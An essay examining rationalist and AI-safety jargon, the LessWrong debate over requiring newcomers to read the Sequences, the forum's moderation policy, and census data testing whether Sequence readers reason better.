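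Sabien acknowledges in his chapter that the technique had not yet been formally studied. A CFAR instructor who had spent a year improving the class could recall disputes the technique had resolved completely, though most were between CFAR staff. He thought most of the value came from using parts of it in normal conversation, such as asking yourself what would change your mind, and that the class was most useful for spreading the word "crux". In plain English, the whole technique is to look for a question whose answer would change both people's minds.

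### Steelman and the Ideological Turing Test

"Steelman" translates well as "the best case for the other side", and the practice is much older than the word. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Steelmanning" and Interpretive Charity*, a law professor recommends steelmanning as an exercise for students, who have to understand the strongest arguments against their own position. The word has spread well beyond LessWrong. The economics blogger Noah Smith recalls in *Against steelmanning* that an editor at the *Washington Post* asked him for a series "steelmanning" Donald Trump's economic proposals.

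The word "steelman" leaves unclear whose argument it refers to. Suppose an AI ethics researcher complains that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is harming today. A safety researcher steelmans her complaint by saying that money for AI research is limited and may do more good if spent on present harms. He has an answer to this reasonable argument, but she meant that companies talk about distant dangers to avoid regulation now. His answer doesn't address her argument, and he may think he has dealt with its strongest form.

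He would have failed what the economist Bryan Caplan called the Ideological Turing Test. Caplan adapted Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation to test whether someone can state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, crediting the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, gives a similar rule in plain words. He says a critic should first restate the other person's position so well that the other person thanks the critic and wishes they had put it that way.

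The blogger Ozy Brennan attacked steelmanning in a 2016 post, also called "Against Steelmanning". As Smith restates Brennan's point, someone who rejects an idea is a poor judge of its best version. Smith opposes mass deportation, and one of the better honest arguments he can find for it is that it might make room for more legal immigration, which most of its supporters don't want. He could argue more persuasively, as a hired lawyer would, but only by defending claims he thinks are false.

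Rob Bensinger, who edited the Sequences into a book, collected the case against steelmanning in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022). He thinks steelmanning is useful for brainstorming but shouldn't be a standard part of arguments. He argues that what someone believes is a question of fact, and that replacing a mistaken belief with a more sensible one makes it harder to notice the mistake or to understand what the person does next. He would rather people tried to learn about the subject, pass each other's Ideological Turing Tests and find cruxes.

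Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who found that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". He also quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote the Sequences, as saying that people should stop steelmanning each other. So a newcomer who learns to steelman colleagues to sound like a rationalist is copying a habit that Yudkowsky has rejected.

Zack M. Davis replied in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024) that he usually wants to know about the world, and other people's beliefs interest him mainly as a means to that. He couldn't pass an Ideological Turing Test for believers in extrasensory perception, and doesn't think learning to would be worth the time. But if someone makes a flawed criticism of his ideas, he wants to repair it, because the repaired version may reveal a real weakness. Programmers do this all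 the time when they accept a colleague's suggestion with a few corrections. Davis also wouldn't want critics to have to pass an Ideological Turing Test for his views first, because he would then hear about fewer of his mistakes.

JP Addison's *In favor of steelmanning* (2023) likewise defends the practice as a way to take whatever is useful from other people's ideas. A commenter under *Steelmanning as an especially insidious form of strawmanning* explained well how this differs from passing an Ideological Turing Test. If the other side vanished tomorrow, learning to pass its test would be a waste of time, but its arguments might still contain something true. Another commenter, under Bensinger's post, argued that a philosophy paper criticising another should consider nearby arguments that might work better, because readers want to know whether the conclusion is right.

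A commenter on Davis's post mostly resolves the dispute by suggesting that people steelman positions rather than each other. A team deciding whether to release a model needs the strongest arguments on each side, whether or not anyone on the team believes them. Someone trying to persuade a particular colleague, or to work with her, needs to know what she thinks. People run into trouble when they mistake one of these tasks for the other.

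Plain English makes that mistake harder. A speaker who says "Is this what you mean?" is checking the colleague's view, and one who says "Here's a different argument for your conclusion" is clearly offering a new argument. "Let me steelman that" could introduce either, and it can also imply that the speaker understands the view better than the colleague does. A commenter on *In favor of steelmanning* liked the phrase "fanfiction of your idea" because it removes that implication.

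### Words that look clear and aren't

Some terms cause more trouble than "steelman" because people don't notice that they need explaining.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an "existential risk" as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, which the term suggests, but also a permanent dystopia or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. People who work on these risks sometimes use the term to mean only extinction, and sometimes use it for disasters that humanity would recover from. If one person puts "existential risk from AI" at 20% and another puts it at 5%, they may be using different definitions rather than disagreeing. "Extinction risk" is clearer when the speaker means only extinction.

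The "unilateralist's curse" has a more specific meaning than many people realise. Suppose ten well-meaning laboratories each have to decide whether it would be safe to publish a dangerous method, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it would. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The method becomes public if the most optimistic laboratory misjudges it, however careful the others are. People sometimes use the term for the simpler point that harm is more likely when more people are able to cause it. That point needs no special name, and it also applies to careless and malicious people.

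"Slow takeoff" misleads in a different way. "Takeoff" is the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and researchers call it slow if progress is gradual. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), the LessWrong writer Raemon argues that a gradual takeoff may well finish earlier than a sudden one, because AI would already be speeding up AI research. He worries that policymakers will hear "slow" and think they have plenty of time, and he suggests replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp".

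Some readers thought the old terms made sense. If one person drives from Los Angeles to New York on Monday and another flies there on Friday, nobody calls flying slower because the flyer arrives later. But a policymaker who hears "slow takeoff" doesn't know whether it refers to the speed of the journey or the date of arrival. Another reader suggested naming the length, as in "a months-long takeoff", which seems best if the speaker has a length in mind.

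Terms from outside the rationalist community can also carry assumptions. In reinforcement learning, engineers score a system's outputs and adjust the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. They call the score "reward", which suggests that the system wants it. It is an open question whether this training produces a system that wants the score, but the name makes it easy to assume that it does. In the 1970s the AI researcher Drew McDermott advised colleagues who had named part of a program "understand" to rename it "G0034" and then see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something.

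Few people would want to read a paper written like that. But McDermott's advice works well as a private check, much like Yudkowsky's suggestion to ban a word and try to make the point without it. These arguments continue on LessWrong, where posts from 2026 include one about confusion over "reward hacking" and another that distinguishes two meanings of "alignment".

### Which terms are worth keeping

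In *Against jargon*, Askell uses "jargon" only for terms that do more harm than good in a particular setting. "Equitable relief" is fine between lawyers but may be jargon when a politician uses it with voters. She suggests asking whether a concept is useful and hard to convey briefly, whether people are likely to build on it, and whether it has a precise definition in plain English. The name should also be close to an ordinary description, so that people who don't know the definition still get roughly the right idea. For example, she would replace "glopping" with "emotionally charged debating".

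The term "unilateralist's curse" is useful because it names an idea that takes a paragraph to explain and that people can build on. The same is true of "Bayes' rule". But someone who says "I went from 20% to 43%" can be using Bayes' rule without needing the word "update", and people often say "I updated" when they haven't used the rule. For someone who isn't going to give numbers, "I now think it's more likely" is clearer than "I updated" and loses nothing.

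"Crux" is the easiest of the everyday terms to defend, because the idea is useful and the obvious substitutes don't mean the same thing. A noun for it may well help people who discuss disagreements all day, provided they explain it to newcomers, who will otherwise assume they know what it means. The question "What would change your mind?" is just as precise, though, and needs no explanation. "Double crux" is useful mainly as the name of a procedure, for people who want to teach or criticise it.

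"Steelman" adds nothing to "the best case for the other side", and it blurs the difference between what someone thinks and what they might have argued. Its main advantage is that so many people now know it. The Ideological Turing Test is a good idea, but its name is unhelpful. Listeners need to know about Turing's test to understand the name, which also suggests that the aim is to do an impression of one's opponents. Bensinger therefore has to add that he doesn't care whether people can imitate their opponents' jargon. The question "Would you put it that way yourself?" conveys the idea immediately.

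"Epistemic status" is only a label, and what follows it is often in plain English. Addison, for example, mentions that other people found the argument helpful and admits not having followed the whole dispute. The note would mean the same thing under the heading "How sure I am". "Inferential distance" conveys a little more, because it suggests that the listener is several steps of reasoning away and that one definition may not be enough. A speaker who notices this could say "There are a few things I need to explain first".

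## The dispute over whether newcomers should read the Sequences

LessWrong users have argued since at least 2012 about whether people should read the Sequences before joining in. At first they mostly wanted better conversations on the forum. As interest in AI grew, they also argued about whether anyone could think properly about AI risk without reading the essays.

### The complaint that LessWrong was too easy to join

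In 2012 a LessWrong user complained that the forum was not exclusive enough. The user jokingly called it a "phyg", which is "cult" with each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet, so that search engines wouldn't associate LessWrong with the word. The user argued that discussions there were unusually good because many participants had read the Sequences, but that people who hadn't read them kept making mistakes the essays deal with, such as assuming that a clever enough AI would know right from wrong. Correcting these mistakes took time that members would rather have spent on new questions, so the user wanted members to push newcomers harder to do the reading.

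The user also admitted ignoring comments that contradicted the Sequences, because it was hard to tell an informed critic from someone repeating a familiar error. They knew they were missing good criticism this way, and hoped the problem would be solved if the forum's members were better read.

Many of the replies were about the reading load. One commenter quoted a joke from RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, that telling someone to read the Sequences was the forum's way of swearing at them. This commenter had read about a fifth of the essays, which takes about 13 hours rather than the 67 needed for all of them, and recognised every idea that people referred to. Recognising an idea is easier than using it, but the background members shared in practice may have been much smaller than the full Sequences.

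Yudkowsky's essays on quantum physics show why it's hard to justify requiring newcomers to read all of the Sequences. In them he defends an interpretation of quantum mechanics that many physicists reject, and he draws on them in later essays about personal identity and decision theory. A reviewer with a strong physics background skimmed most of them and found no glaring errors, but thought they contained too little insight for their length. A newcomer who wants to test language models for dangerous behaviour could skip them all.

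The demand that newcomers read the Sequences softened during the discussion. A lawyer interested in human biases but not in AI pointed out that a stricter forum would exclude people like him. The original poster answered that he was welcome, and that the problem was people who wrote about AI or philosophy without knowing the standard arguments. Another user, who had told people to read all the essays or go elsewhere, withdrew this and asked only that they make an effort. Someone else suggested linking to the relevant essay whenever a newcomer made a mistake. This would take an established member a minute and the newcomer perhaps ten, and it would show the newcomer what the mistake was.

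### Does the case for AI risk depend on the essays?

The 2022 post *Read the Sequences* makes a modest case for doing so. While leading an introductory course on effective altruism, its author noticed that a convincing answer came to mind almost at once whenever a participant raised an unfamiliar criticism. The essays on rationalisation made the author distrust those answers. The post also cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that only about fifty people in the world could make a case for working on alignment that he wouldn't consider clearly flawed. If he is even roughly right, many people in the field are repeating arguments they couldn't have worked out for themselves.

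One commenter made a much stronger claim, that the Sequences are by far the best long text for anyone who wants to start working on alignment. The argument has four premises:

1. Sensible views about AI risk depend on more basic ideas about evidence, minds and values.
2. Most newcomers don't have those ideas.
3. The Sequences teach them.
4. Nothing else teaches them as well for the same effort.

Some questions do depend on basic ideas. Someone who believes that intelligence always brings kindness will see little reason to worry about a very intelligent machine. But an engineer can find out whether a model cheats on its tests without settling any general question about minds.

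The commenter said that most of their conversations about alignment with people who had arrived in the past five years consisted of summarising the essays, and offered this as evidence that newcomers lack the ideas. It also suggests a quicker remedy, because newcomers don't need to do forty hours of reading first if a summary is enough to let them join the conversation.

Whether the Sequences teach the right things is harder to settle. The commenter who could find no sequence about AI risk recommended reports by Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, among others, and two papers that list open problems in machine-learning safety. Another defender of the Sequences replied that most of these introductions give readers very little chance to test or build on their own beliefs. That is a good objection to a text that only presents conclusions, but long essays have much the same weakness. In a passage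 of his preface quoted under *PSA*, Yudkowsky admits that he neglected practice, chose impressive-sounding, abstract problems as his examples, and paid too little attention to action. He still thought the essays had helped a surprising number of people, though not reliably.

The claim that nothing else is as good as the Sequences led to an argument over whether newcomers should read other books instead. A commenter on *Read the Sequences* worried that the essays pass on "a somewhat packaged worldview" and preferred original sources, including a textbook on probability and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. They also suggested reading *Superforecasting* and making a hundred forecasts. A defender answered that the commenter's list covered less than half of what the Sequences do and left out decision theory, evolution and AI risk. The list also had about fifteen books, which would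 take most people longer to read than the Sequences.

In a 2014 comment mentioned in a footnote to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, Yudkowsky estimated that the Sequences were 60% standard positions, 25% ideas available elsewhere with some effort, and 15% original ideas. By that estimate, a newcomer could get 85% of the content from other authors. Having it all in one place is still worth something, and *Read the Sequences* reports that its author learned more per hour from the essays than from the books behind them.

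The range of subjects put one reader off, because nobody could be an expert on all of them. A philosophy student found the philosophical essays weak and thought Yudkowsky often answered only the weaker criticisms of his favourite theories. The student also pointed out that Yudkowsky's "requiredism" is what philosophers call compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if everything they do has a prior cause. A newcomer who knows only Yudkowsky's name for the idea will have trouble finding what others have written about it.

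Others defended Yudkowsky by citing a survey in which about half of philosophers accepted or leaned towards some of his main positions, such as physicalism, the view that everything is physical. But a popular conclusion can still rest on a weak argument, and the arguments matter more than the conclusions for people who want to learn how to reason.

### Assumptions from before deep learning

Yudkowsky finished the Sequences before deep learning, the training of large neural networks on huge amounts of data, became the main approach to AI. One long-standing LessWrong member has argued that some of his assumptions have aged badly.

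According to this critic, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby strongly influenced Yudkowsky. They regard the mind as a collection of specialised programs that evolved for particular tasks, such as recognising faces. In a 2007 paper, Yudkowsky accused AI researchers of "physics envy" for hoping to find one simple process behind intelligence. Since then, fairly simple, general training methods have produced systems that can recognise images and use language, without engineers building a special part for each ability. The critic concludes that the researchers Yudkowsky dismissed were largely right, and that the essays passed his mistake on to a generation of AI safety researchers.

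Another user kept asking which essay was wrong. The critic pointed to Yudkowsky's sources and general outlook, and explained that the complaint was about background assumptions and their effect on AI safety, not about the essays' value as advice on reasoning. The critic's case is therefore strong on the history of AI but weaker on the text itself.

Some of the essays have held up better than others. Language models have learned a great deal from human writing about what people want, so a newcomer who concludes from "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" that the main problem is getting a machine to understand a request will be badly prepared for current systems. But a system can understand what people want and still do something else, and that problem doesn't depend on how the human brain evolved.

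The critic also allowed that the Sequences teach readers to update on new evidence, which should help them correct the essays' own mistakes. This habit will help someone who already knows about deep learning, but a beginner may be willing to drop outdated claims without knowing which ones they are. That's a reason to read a current introduction to AI first and the Sequences afterwards, if at all.

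### What LessWrong asks of new users

In April 2023, when traffic was about double that of a year earlier, the moderator Raemon announced stricter rules in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. Many of the new arrivals wanted to talk about AI and had no particular interest in the forum's standards of reasoning. Raemon wrote that the moderators expected participants to have "absorbed the set of principles in The Sequences", though people could sometimes pick up the norms as they joined discussions.

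The moderators softened this apparent reading requirement in the comments. One didn't want to require everyone to read half a million words before posting. The moderators might still reject a post for a mistake that the essays would have taught its author to avoid, such as treating an AI too much like a human. So they judge newcomers by what they write, and someone who learned to avoid the same mistakes elsewhere should pass.

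Moderators now review every new user's first post and comment before it appears. Soon after this began, one moderator reported rejecting about nine comments a day, while two or three a day from fairly new users met the standard. *Rejected Content Section* describes how moderators publish rejected material without the author's name so that others can check their decisions.

Another moderator, Ruby, argued in *LW moderation* (2023) that the right standard depends on how many people are joining. Moderators make mistakes, so a strict standard will exclude some good contributors and a loose one will admit more bad posts. Suppose established members write 100 good comments a day and newcomers write ten, eight of them poor. Without any filter, about 7% of the comments would be poor. If newcomers wrote 100 and 80 were poor, the figure would be 40%, and good contributors might start to leave.

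That argument is sound for a forum, where every poor comment takes up the time of everyone who reads it. It's much weaker for AI safety as a whole, because an engineer who has never heard of the Sequences can join a research team without making anyone else's work worse.

A member who also worked in academia saw a double standard. This member argued that LessWrong users complain when academics ignore them for lacking degrees and publications, but then turn away newcomers who lack the forum's own background, even though those newcomers may know other useful things. A moderator replied that explaining the basics is fine while newcomers are few, but becomes impractical when they threaten to outnumber everyone else. Another user said they did not care what academics thought.

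The *New User's Guide*, also written by a moderator, strongly encourages people to read the Sequences but says they don't have to know every idea to get started. A draft of the guide, posted under the heading *Feedback please*, called the Sequences "the foundational cultural/values document of LessWrong". The finished guide doesn't use that phrase, and it says that some of the forum's common ideas come from elsewhere. But it sets a particularly high standard for first posts about AI.

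The guide compares knowing these ideas to knowing calculus at a mathematics conference, but mathematicians don't mind which textbook someone learned calculus from. A commenter on *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* similarly said that people can get the Sequences' principles from reading the physicist Richard Feynman or from being a good scientist. Another thought it would be odd to expect someone to have read the essays before posting on the linked Alignment Forum about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

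The moderators had good reason not to require the whole text, since its length was already putting new users off. Both Raemon's announcement and the guide now suggest starting with the selection of fifty essays. If those are of average length, they take about six hours to read, which removes most of the reading burden.

One moderator recommended that people whose first posts on AI fell short do about sixteen hours of background reading and think seriously about a single question for four hours before trying again. The moderator was content to lose anyone with confused views who wouldn't do this. Twenty hours is a lot to ask of someone with a demanding job, but they would spend at least four of those hours doing the kind of work they hope to do.

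By early 2026 people were submitting text written by language models, which gave the moderators a new problem. The policy in *New LessWrong editor, also an update to our LLM policy* allows first-time users to include almost none of it and leaves the quality standard for their posts unchanged. The moderators want to know what the person posting believes, and a model's fluent paragraph is poor evidence of that. In *A letter to the Editor*, a new member describes taking a break from the recommended reading to look through the rejected posts, and being surprised at how many the moderators had rejected because they suspected a language model wrote them. A model can also convincingly imitate someone who has read the Sequences, so it is now harder to tell from a newcomer's first post what they have read or understood.

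### Requirement or recommendation?

A reading requirement makes sense if a text teaches something necessary that people can't easily learn elsewhere, and if somebody can check that they learned it. The Sequences do badly on the last two conditions. Yudkowsky himself estimates that most of the ideas are available elsewhere. One user who tried to build an automated test of whether people had absorbed the essays doubted that anyone could really measure it. Another expected such a test to reward "password-guessing", or learning which phrases were supposed to come next.

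Some defend the barrier because it puts newcomers off. A commenter on *Feedback please*, discussing the draft guide, argued that anyone repelled by the community's strange ideas would have been a poor fit and had better "fail fast". That may be true of a forum whose members enjoy strange ideas, but this filter would be a poor way to choose AI safety researchers, because disliking Yudkowsky's essays isn't much evidence that someone would be bad at finding faults in a model.

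Personal accounts differ. One user, who joined in 2022, believed their life would have gone much better if someone had pressed them to read the Sequences at the start. Another had read few of the essays early on and felt they had picked up the forum's way of talking perfectly well. Both accounts come from people who stayed on LessWrong, and those who gave up on the essays and left are unlikely to have commented.

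These arguments support a narrow reading requirement for forum posts, but only a recommendation for the field. It's reasonable to ask someone who attacks a well-known argument to learn what it is first, which usually takes an essay or two. Otherwise, the fifty selected essays are worth suggesting to people who like that sort of writing and haven't met the ideas before. *Read the Sequences* mentions well-read friends of the writer who already knew much of what the essays contain, and says its advice would be different for people who had made the Sequences "their whole personality".

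Newcomers can learn the same habits from other works. *If I Were Emperor of New AI Safety Researcher Training*, a reading list from April 2026, says instruction in careful reasoning is "painfully lacking". It recommends Carl Sagan's *The Demon-Haunted World* or, as substitutes, works by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Philip Tetlock and Feynman. Leaving out the Sequences isn't a rejection of Yudkowsky, since the list was meant for neglected works, preferably from outside the AI safety community, and it includes one of his later essays among the classics.

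### When a text about criticism becomes an authority

The Sequences contain several warnings against treating them as an authority, and a reader who absorbed those warnings would be quick to argue with the Sequences. "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" argues that groups with unusual goals drift towards cultishness unless they keep resisting it. "Cached Thoughts" describes how people repeat ideas they have never examined. In another essay, Yudkowsky warns that people who learn about biases may just get better at dismissing arguments they dislike.

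Requiring newcomers to read the Sequences gives those who want the moderators' approval a good reason to repeat the accepted answer about AI and values, and much less reason to say that an essay seems wrong. They may end up with the kind of unexamined belief that "Cached Thoughts" describes.

Requiring a long text can also make agreement look stronger than it is. Suppose 100 people start the Sequences, and half of them would agree with Yudkowsky about AI if they finished. Of those 50, 40 finish. The other 50 find the early essays unconvincing, and only ten of them finish. If only people who have finished may criticise the essays, 80% of the people allowed to criticise them will agree with him. Members might take this as evidence that informed people find the arguments convincing, even though most of the people who were unconvinced had stopped reading.

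There was some sign of this in the 2012 dispute, when a commenter observed that LessWrong treated intelligent criticism politely but rarely absorbed it. As far as they could remember, the community hadn't rejected any major point in the Sequences, though one would expect a work of that length to have got some things badly wrong. Members had just stopped mentioning a few of the ideas.

The moderators do try to protect dissent. In their draft advice to people whose posts they have rejected, they say that a good way to disagree is to criticise the reasons for a common view as well as the view itself. They are sceptical of pessimists as well as people who dismiss AI risk. One moderator complained about poorly argued posts claiming that alignment is doomed, despite not strongly disagreeing with the conclusion.

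Some users commenting on the 2023 announcement wanted to give new members an official version of "Basics of Rationalist Discourse", a set of guidelines by Duncan Sabien, who also wrote the CFAR chapter on double crux. LessWrong lets some authors ban people from commenting on their posts, and Sabien had banned several critics. One of them, Said Achmiz, argued that nobody should trust discussion rules if critics of those rules couldn't comment on them. The moderators agreed that any official version should be open to comments from everyone, though they would make the final decision themselves.

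One moderator also suggested compiling an index of the most common disagreements with LessWrong's prevailing views, with links to the arguments on each side. A newcomer could read it in an afternoon and learn what members believe and where they might be wrong.

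## Surveys comparing readers of the Sequences with other members

If the Sequences teach people to reason better, LessWrong members who have read them should do better on tests of judgment than members who haven't. The LessWrong census, an online survey that volunteers have run in most years since 2009, is a rough way to check this. Respondents report how much of the Sequences they have read, and some editions have included forecasts, trivia questions and puzzles designed to reveal common errors.

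The best evidence that the Sequences help comes from 2012, when people with closer ties to LessWrong did better on several reasoning problems. In more recent data, people who had read the Sequences forecast about as well as everyone else and did better on one test of logic. The recent samples are too small to show whether the essays help.

### Who answered in 2024

Screwtape, a LessWrong user who organises rationalist meetups, has run the census in recent years. The 2024 edition had 279 respondents, half as many as the year before and far fewer than the 3,083 in 2016. Of the 270 who answered the question about the Sequences, 111 (41%) had read all or nearly all of them. Another 26 had never looked at them, including eight who hadn't known they existed.

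*2011 Survey Results*, by Scott Alexander, the Slate Star Codex blogger who ran the early surveys, found that only 23% of 1,090 respondents had read almost all of the essays. But that was 253 people, more than twice as many as in 2024. The higher percentage in 2024 may just mean that keen readers are more likely to stay on the forum and keep filling in its surveys.

Most census respondents don't work on AI safety. In 2024, about 24% considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, and another 29% chose "sorta". The census is therefore evidence about LessWrong users, and readers who work on AI safety may be different.

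### Forecasting scores

The organiser scored six probability estimates from the 2023 census. Four were forecasts about the following year, such as whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 and whether the Dow Jones share index would rise. For the other two, respondents estimated how likely it was that their IQ was above the median for the survey, and that they had guessed the weight of a Mars rover to within 10%.

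The 80 people who answered all six questions had an average Brier score of 0.2129, where lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The 35 of them who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences averaged 0.2118. To compare these readers with the other 45 people, one first has to work out the others' average:

$$\frac{80 \times 0.2129 - 35 \times 0.2118}{45} \approx 0.2138$$

So the readers did better by 0.002. The standard error indicates how much a gap like this would typically vary by chance, depending on who happened to answer. It depends on how widely individual scores are spread, here a standard deviation of about 0.075, and on the size of each group:

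$$\sqrt{\frac{0.075^2}{35} + \frac{0.075^2}{45}} \approx 0.017$$

The gap is about a ninth of a standard error, and researchers usually want about two standard errors before they take a gap seriously. The data are compatible with readers being about 0.03 better or worse.

That range is wide enough to hide a useful effect. Overconfidence worsened the score of Carla, the forecaster in the earlier example, by only 0.01. If the Sequences removed overconfidence like hers from every reader, a survey with this much variation between people would need almost 900 readers and 900 non-readers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

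The 39 people who had been in the community for more than five years did better, averaging 0.2017. The other 41 must have averaged about 0.2236, a gap of 0.022, or 1.3 standard errors. That is more promising than the result for readers, but still easy to get by chance. The best forecaster had read less than a quarter of the Sequences and had been in the community for under two years, while the worst had read all or nearly all of them.

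Having only six questions would be a problem even with more respondents. Two of the forecasts were about AI, so a group that expected fast progress would have gained or lost points on both together, whatever its general judgment. The analysis also excluded anyone who hadn't reported an IQ, which helps explain why only 80 of the 558 respondents remained.

### Tariffs, cuts and the conjunction fallacy

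The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. People often break this rule when the combination makes a good story, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In the classic example, people read about a politically active woman named Linda and rate her as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

People who see both questions together may notice the trap, so the 2024 census split respondents by whether they were born on an odd or even day of the month. One group gave separate probabilities for new tariffs under Donald Trump and for spending cuts by his Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The other group gave a single probability for both happening. The groups should be similar on average, so if the second gives a higher probability to both than the first gives to the cuts alone, some people are probably committing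 the conjunction fallacy.

The organiser published averages for all respondents and for several groups. The figures for people who hadn't read all or nearly all of the Sequences can be calculated from those averages by subtraction.

| | Cuts alone | Tariffs and cuts | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 23.1% | 25.9% | +2.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 22.7% | 19.1% | −3.6 points | 3.5 points |
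| Everyone else | 23.5% | 30.4% | +6.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Members for over five years | 17.1% | 22.2% | +5.2 points | 3.4 points |

Respondents as a whole failed the test and the readers passed, but each of those gaps is only about one standard error. A direct comparison between readers and everyone else is more favourable to the Sequences. The two groups' gaps differ by 10.5 points, with a standard error of 4.9, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in thirty.

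That would be decent evidence if it were the only comparison. But the organiser, who described the exercise as a fishing expedition, tried six ways of grouping people on this test, ran several other tests, and hadn't registered in advance which result would count. With twenty unrelated comparisons, at least one would look this good by chance about half the time.

Long-standing members failed by more than respondents as a whole, which also fits poorly with the idea that the community teaches people to avoid the fallacy. Regular meetup attendees passed. People who had attended a full CFAR workshop failed, but only 15 of them answered either version.

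Passing isn't very hard either. By the readers' averages, the tariffs would be about 84% likely if the cuts happened (19.1 divided by 22.7), although readers put the tariffs at only 36% overall. The two events were probably connected, since both depended on how much of his programme Trump carried out. But an average can fall below the limit while many individual answers are too high.

Readers also had an advantage because the Sequences discuss the conjunction fallacy by name. Some respondents noticed something odd about the questions. Someone who recognises a textbook example of the fallacy has learned something, but may still commit it when a colleague tells a persuasive story about how an AI project will go.

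### A test of consistent values

In another test, respondents answered four questions that formed a loop: what a LessWrong subscription would be worth per month, what they would pay for five extra IQ points, how many IQ points they would give up for a year's use of language models, and how valuable LessWrong was compared with those models.

Suppose someone gave the median answer to each question. They would pay $20,000 for five IQ points, or $4,000 a point, and would give up 0.65 points for a year of language models. That makes the models worth $2,600 a year to them, or about $217 a month. They also think LessWrong is 0.9 times as valuable as the models, which makes it worth about $195 a month. Yet they would value a subscription at $5, which is 39 times less than their other answers imply.

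Perfectly consistent answers would give a factor of 1. The median was 33 among the 73 people who answered all four questions and 38 among the 36 who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, so the readers were no more consistent.

Some of this inconsistency is rational. The first IQ point someone gains may be worth more to them than the fifth, and people tend to judge subscriptions by what websites usually charge. The 2025 census repeated the test with more consistent wording.

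### Why one trivia question can't measure calibration

The 2024 census also asked people to guess how many interconnected rail stations there are in the Tokyo Metropolis, and how likely their guess was to be within 10% of the right number. On average they said about 20%. The answer was 882. Half of the respondents guessed 200 or fewer, and nobody was within 10%. If the 240 people who gave a probability had been well calibrated, about 47 should have been right.

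In the same census, 74% of those who answered a question about calibration said they were at least somewhat comfortable using it. They may not have been fooling themselves, since the older surveys show that results depend heavily on the question asked.

| Survey | Question | Average confidence | Proportion right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | When did Isaac Newton publish his *Principia*? | 34% | 42% |
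| 2012 | When was Thomas Bayes born? | 34% | About 16% |
| 2024 | How many stations are there in Tokyo? | 20% | 0% |

LessWrong members seemed to go from underconfident to badly overconfident from one year to the next, though their average confidence hardly changed. The difference was that the question about Thomas Bayes's birth year was harder than it looked. Bayes was born in 1701, but the median guess was 1780. One commenter had assumed that Bayes wrote his famous essay on probability in his thirties, and worked backwards from its date. The essay came out after his death, when he would have been 62.

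In *2012 Survey Results*, Alexander called the results "atrocious". People who were about 50% sure of Bayes's birth year were right only 17% of the time. He hoped newcomers were to blame, so he looked separately at about 210 people who had been members for at least two years and had earned at least 100 points from other users' votes, but they did no better.

A commenter on *2012 survey results* explained that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a thousand people answering one question is still a sample of only one question. If that question is misleading, they will all look overconfident, and averaging this out takes a mix of easy and hard questions. The 17% figure doesn't mean that any of these people would be right only 17% of the time across a hundred questions they felt 50% sure about.

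A question can also be too easy. In the 2025 census, respondents had to guess a year to within 10%, and one of them objected that a 10% margin makes little sense for dates. For the American Declaration of Independence, signed in 1776, any answer from about 1600 to 1950 would count as correct. Most people would get that right, so many would look underconfident.

A single question can still be useful for comparing two groups, since anything misleading about it affects both. In 2011 someone compared core members with everyone else on the Newton question. Core members were identified by a combined measure of how much of the Sequences they had read, how long they had been members and how many points they had. Their guesses were slightly closer to the right year, perhaps because they knew a little more history, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance, and they were no better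 calibrated.

### The reasoning problems of 2012

CFAR added five problems adapted from published research on biases in human judgment to the 2012 survey. Respondents showed less bias than people in the original research on all four problems that allowed a comparison, though they still showed clear bias on two or three. People with closer ties to LessWrong, including those who had read more of the Sequences, did better than people with weaker ties on three problems. These differences remained after CFAR accounted for measures of intelligence.

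This is the best result for the Sequences in the census data. The survey had almost 1,200 respondents, the problems had been tested elsewhere, and higher intelligence doesn't seem to explain the differences. But the measure of closeness combined reading with length of membership, activity on the forum and attendance at meetups, so any of these could have caused the differences.

Effort is another possible explanation, since the survey had no time limit and people who love a forum may take more care over its questions. One user checked this by counting the questions people left blank, a rough measure of effort. Those who got the first problem right had answered about one more question than those who got it wrong, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This makes effort a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because someone can answer every question carelessly.

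A commenter doubted that the problems measured what matters, since respondents knew the problems were testing their rationality and could look for the trick. Engineers get no such warning when they have to decide whether a surprising result is a bug.

In the 2013 survey, CFAR tried to measure something closer to daily life by asking what people had gained from the community and how often they adopted useful new techniques. These questions cover more of what a teacher would hope to change, but they rely on respondents to assess themselves.

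The same problem affects a comparison from 2024. About 37% of people who had attended any CFAR class were very comfortable with goal factoring, a CFAR technique for working out what an activity is supposed to achieve, compared with 11% of everyone else. CFAR probably did teach some of them the technique. But the first group had only 19 people, and feeling comfortable with a technique doesn't mean using it well.

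### Agreeing with the community

The surveys show that committed members tend to hold different opinions from newer or less active ones. In an analysis of 822 respondents under *2011 Survey Results*, people with stronger ties to LessWrong thought it more likely that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true and less likely that God exists. They were also more likely to name AI as the greatest threat to humanity. Yudkowsky holds all of these views.

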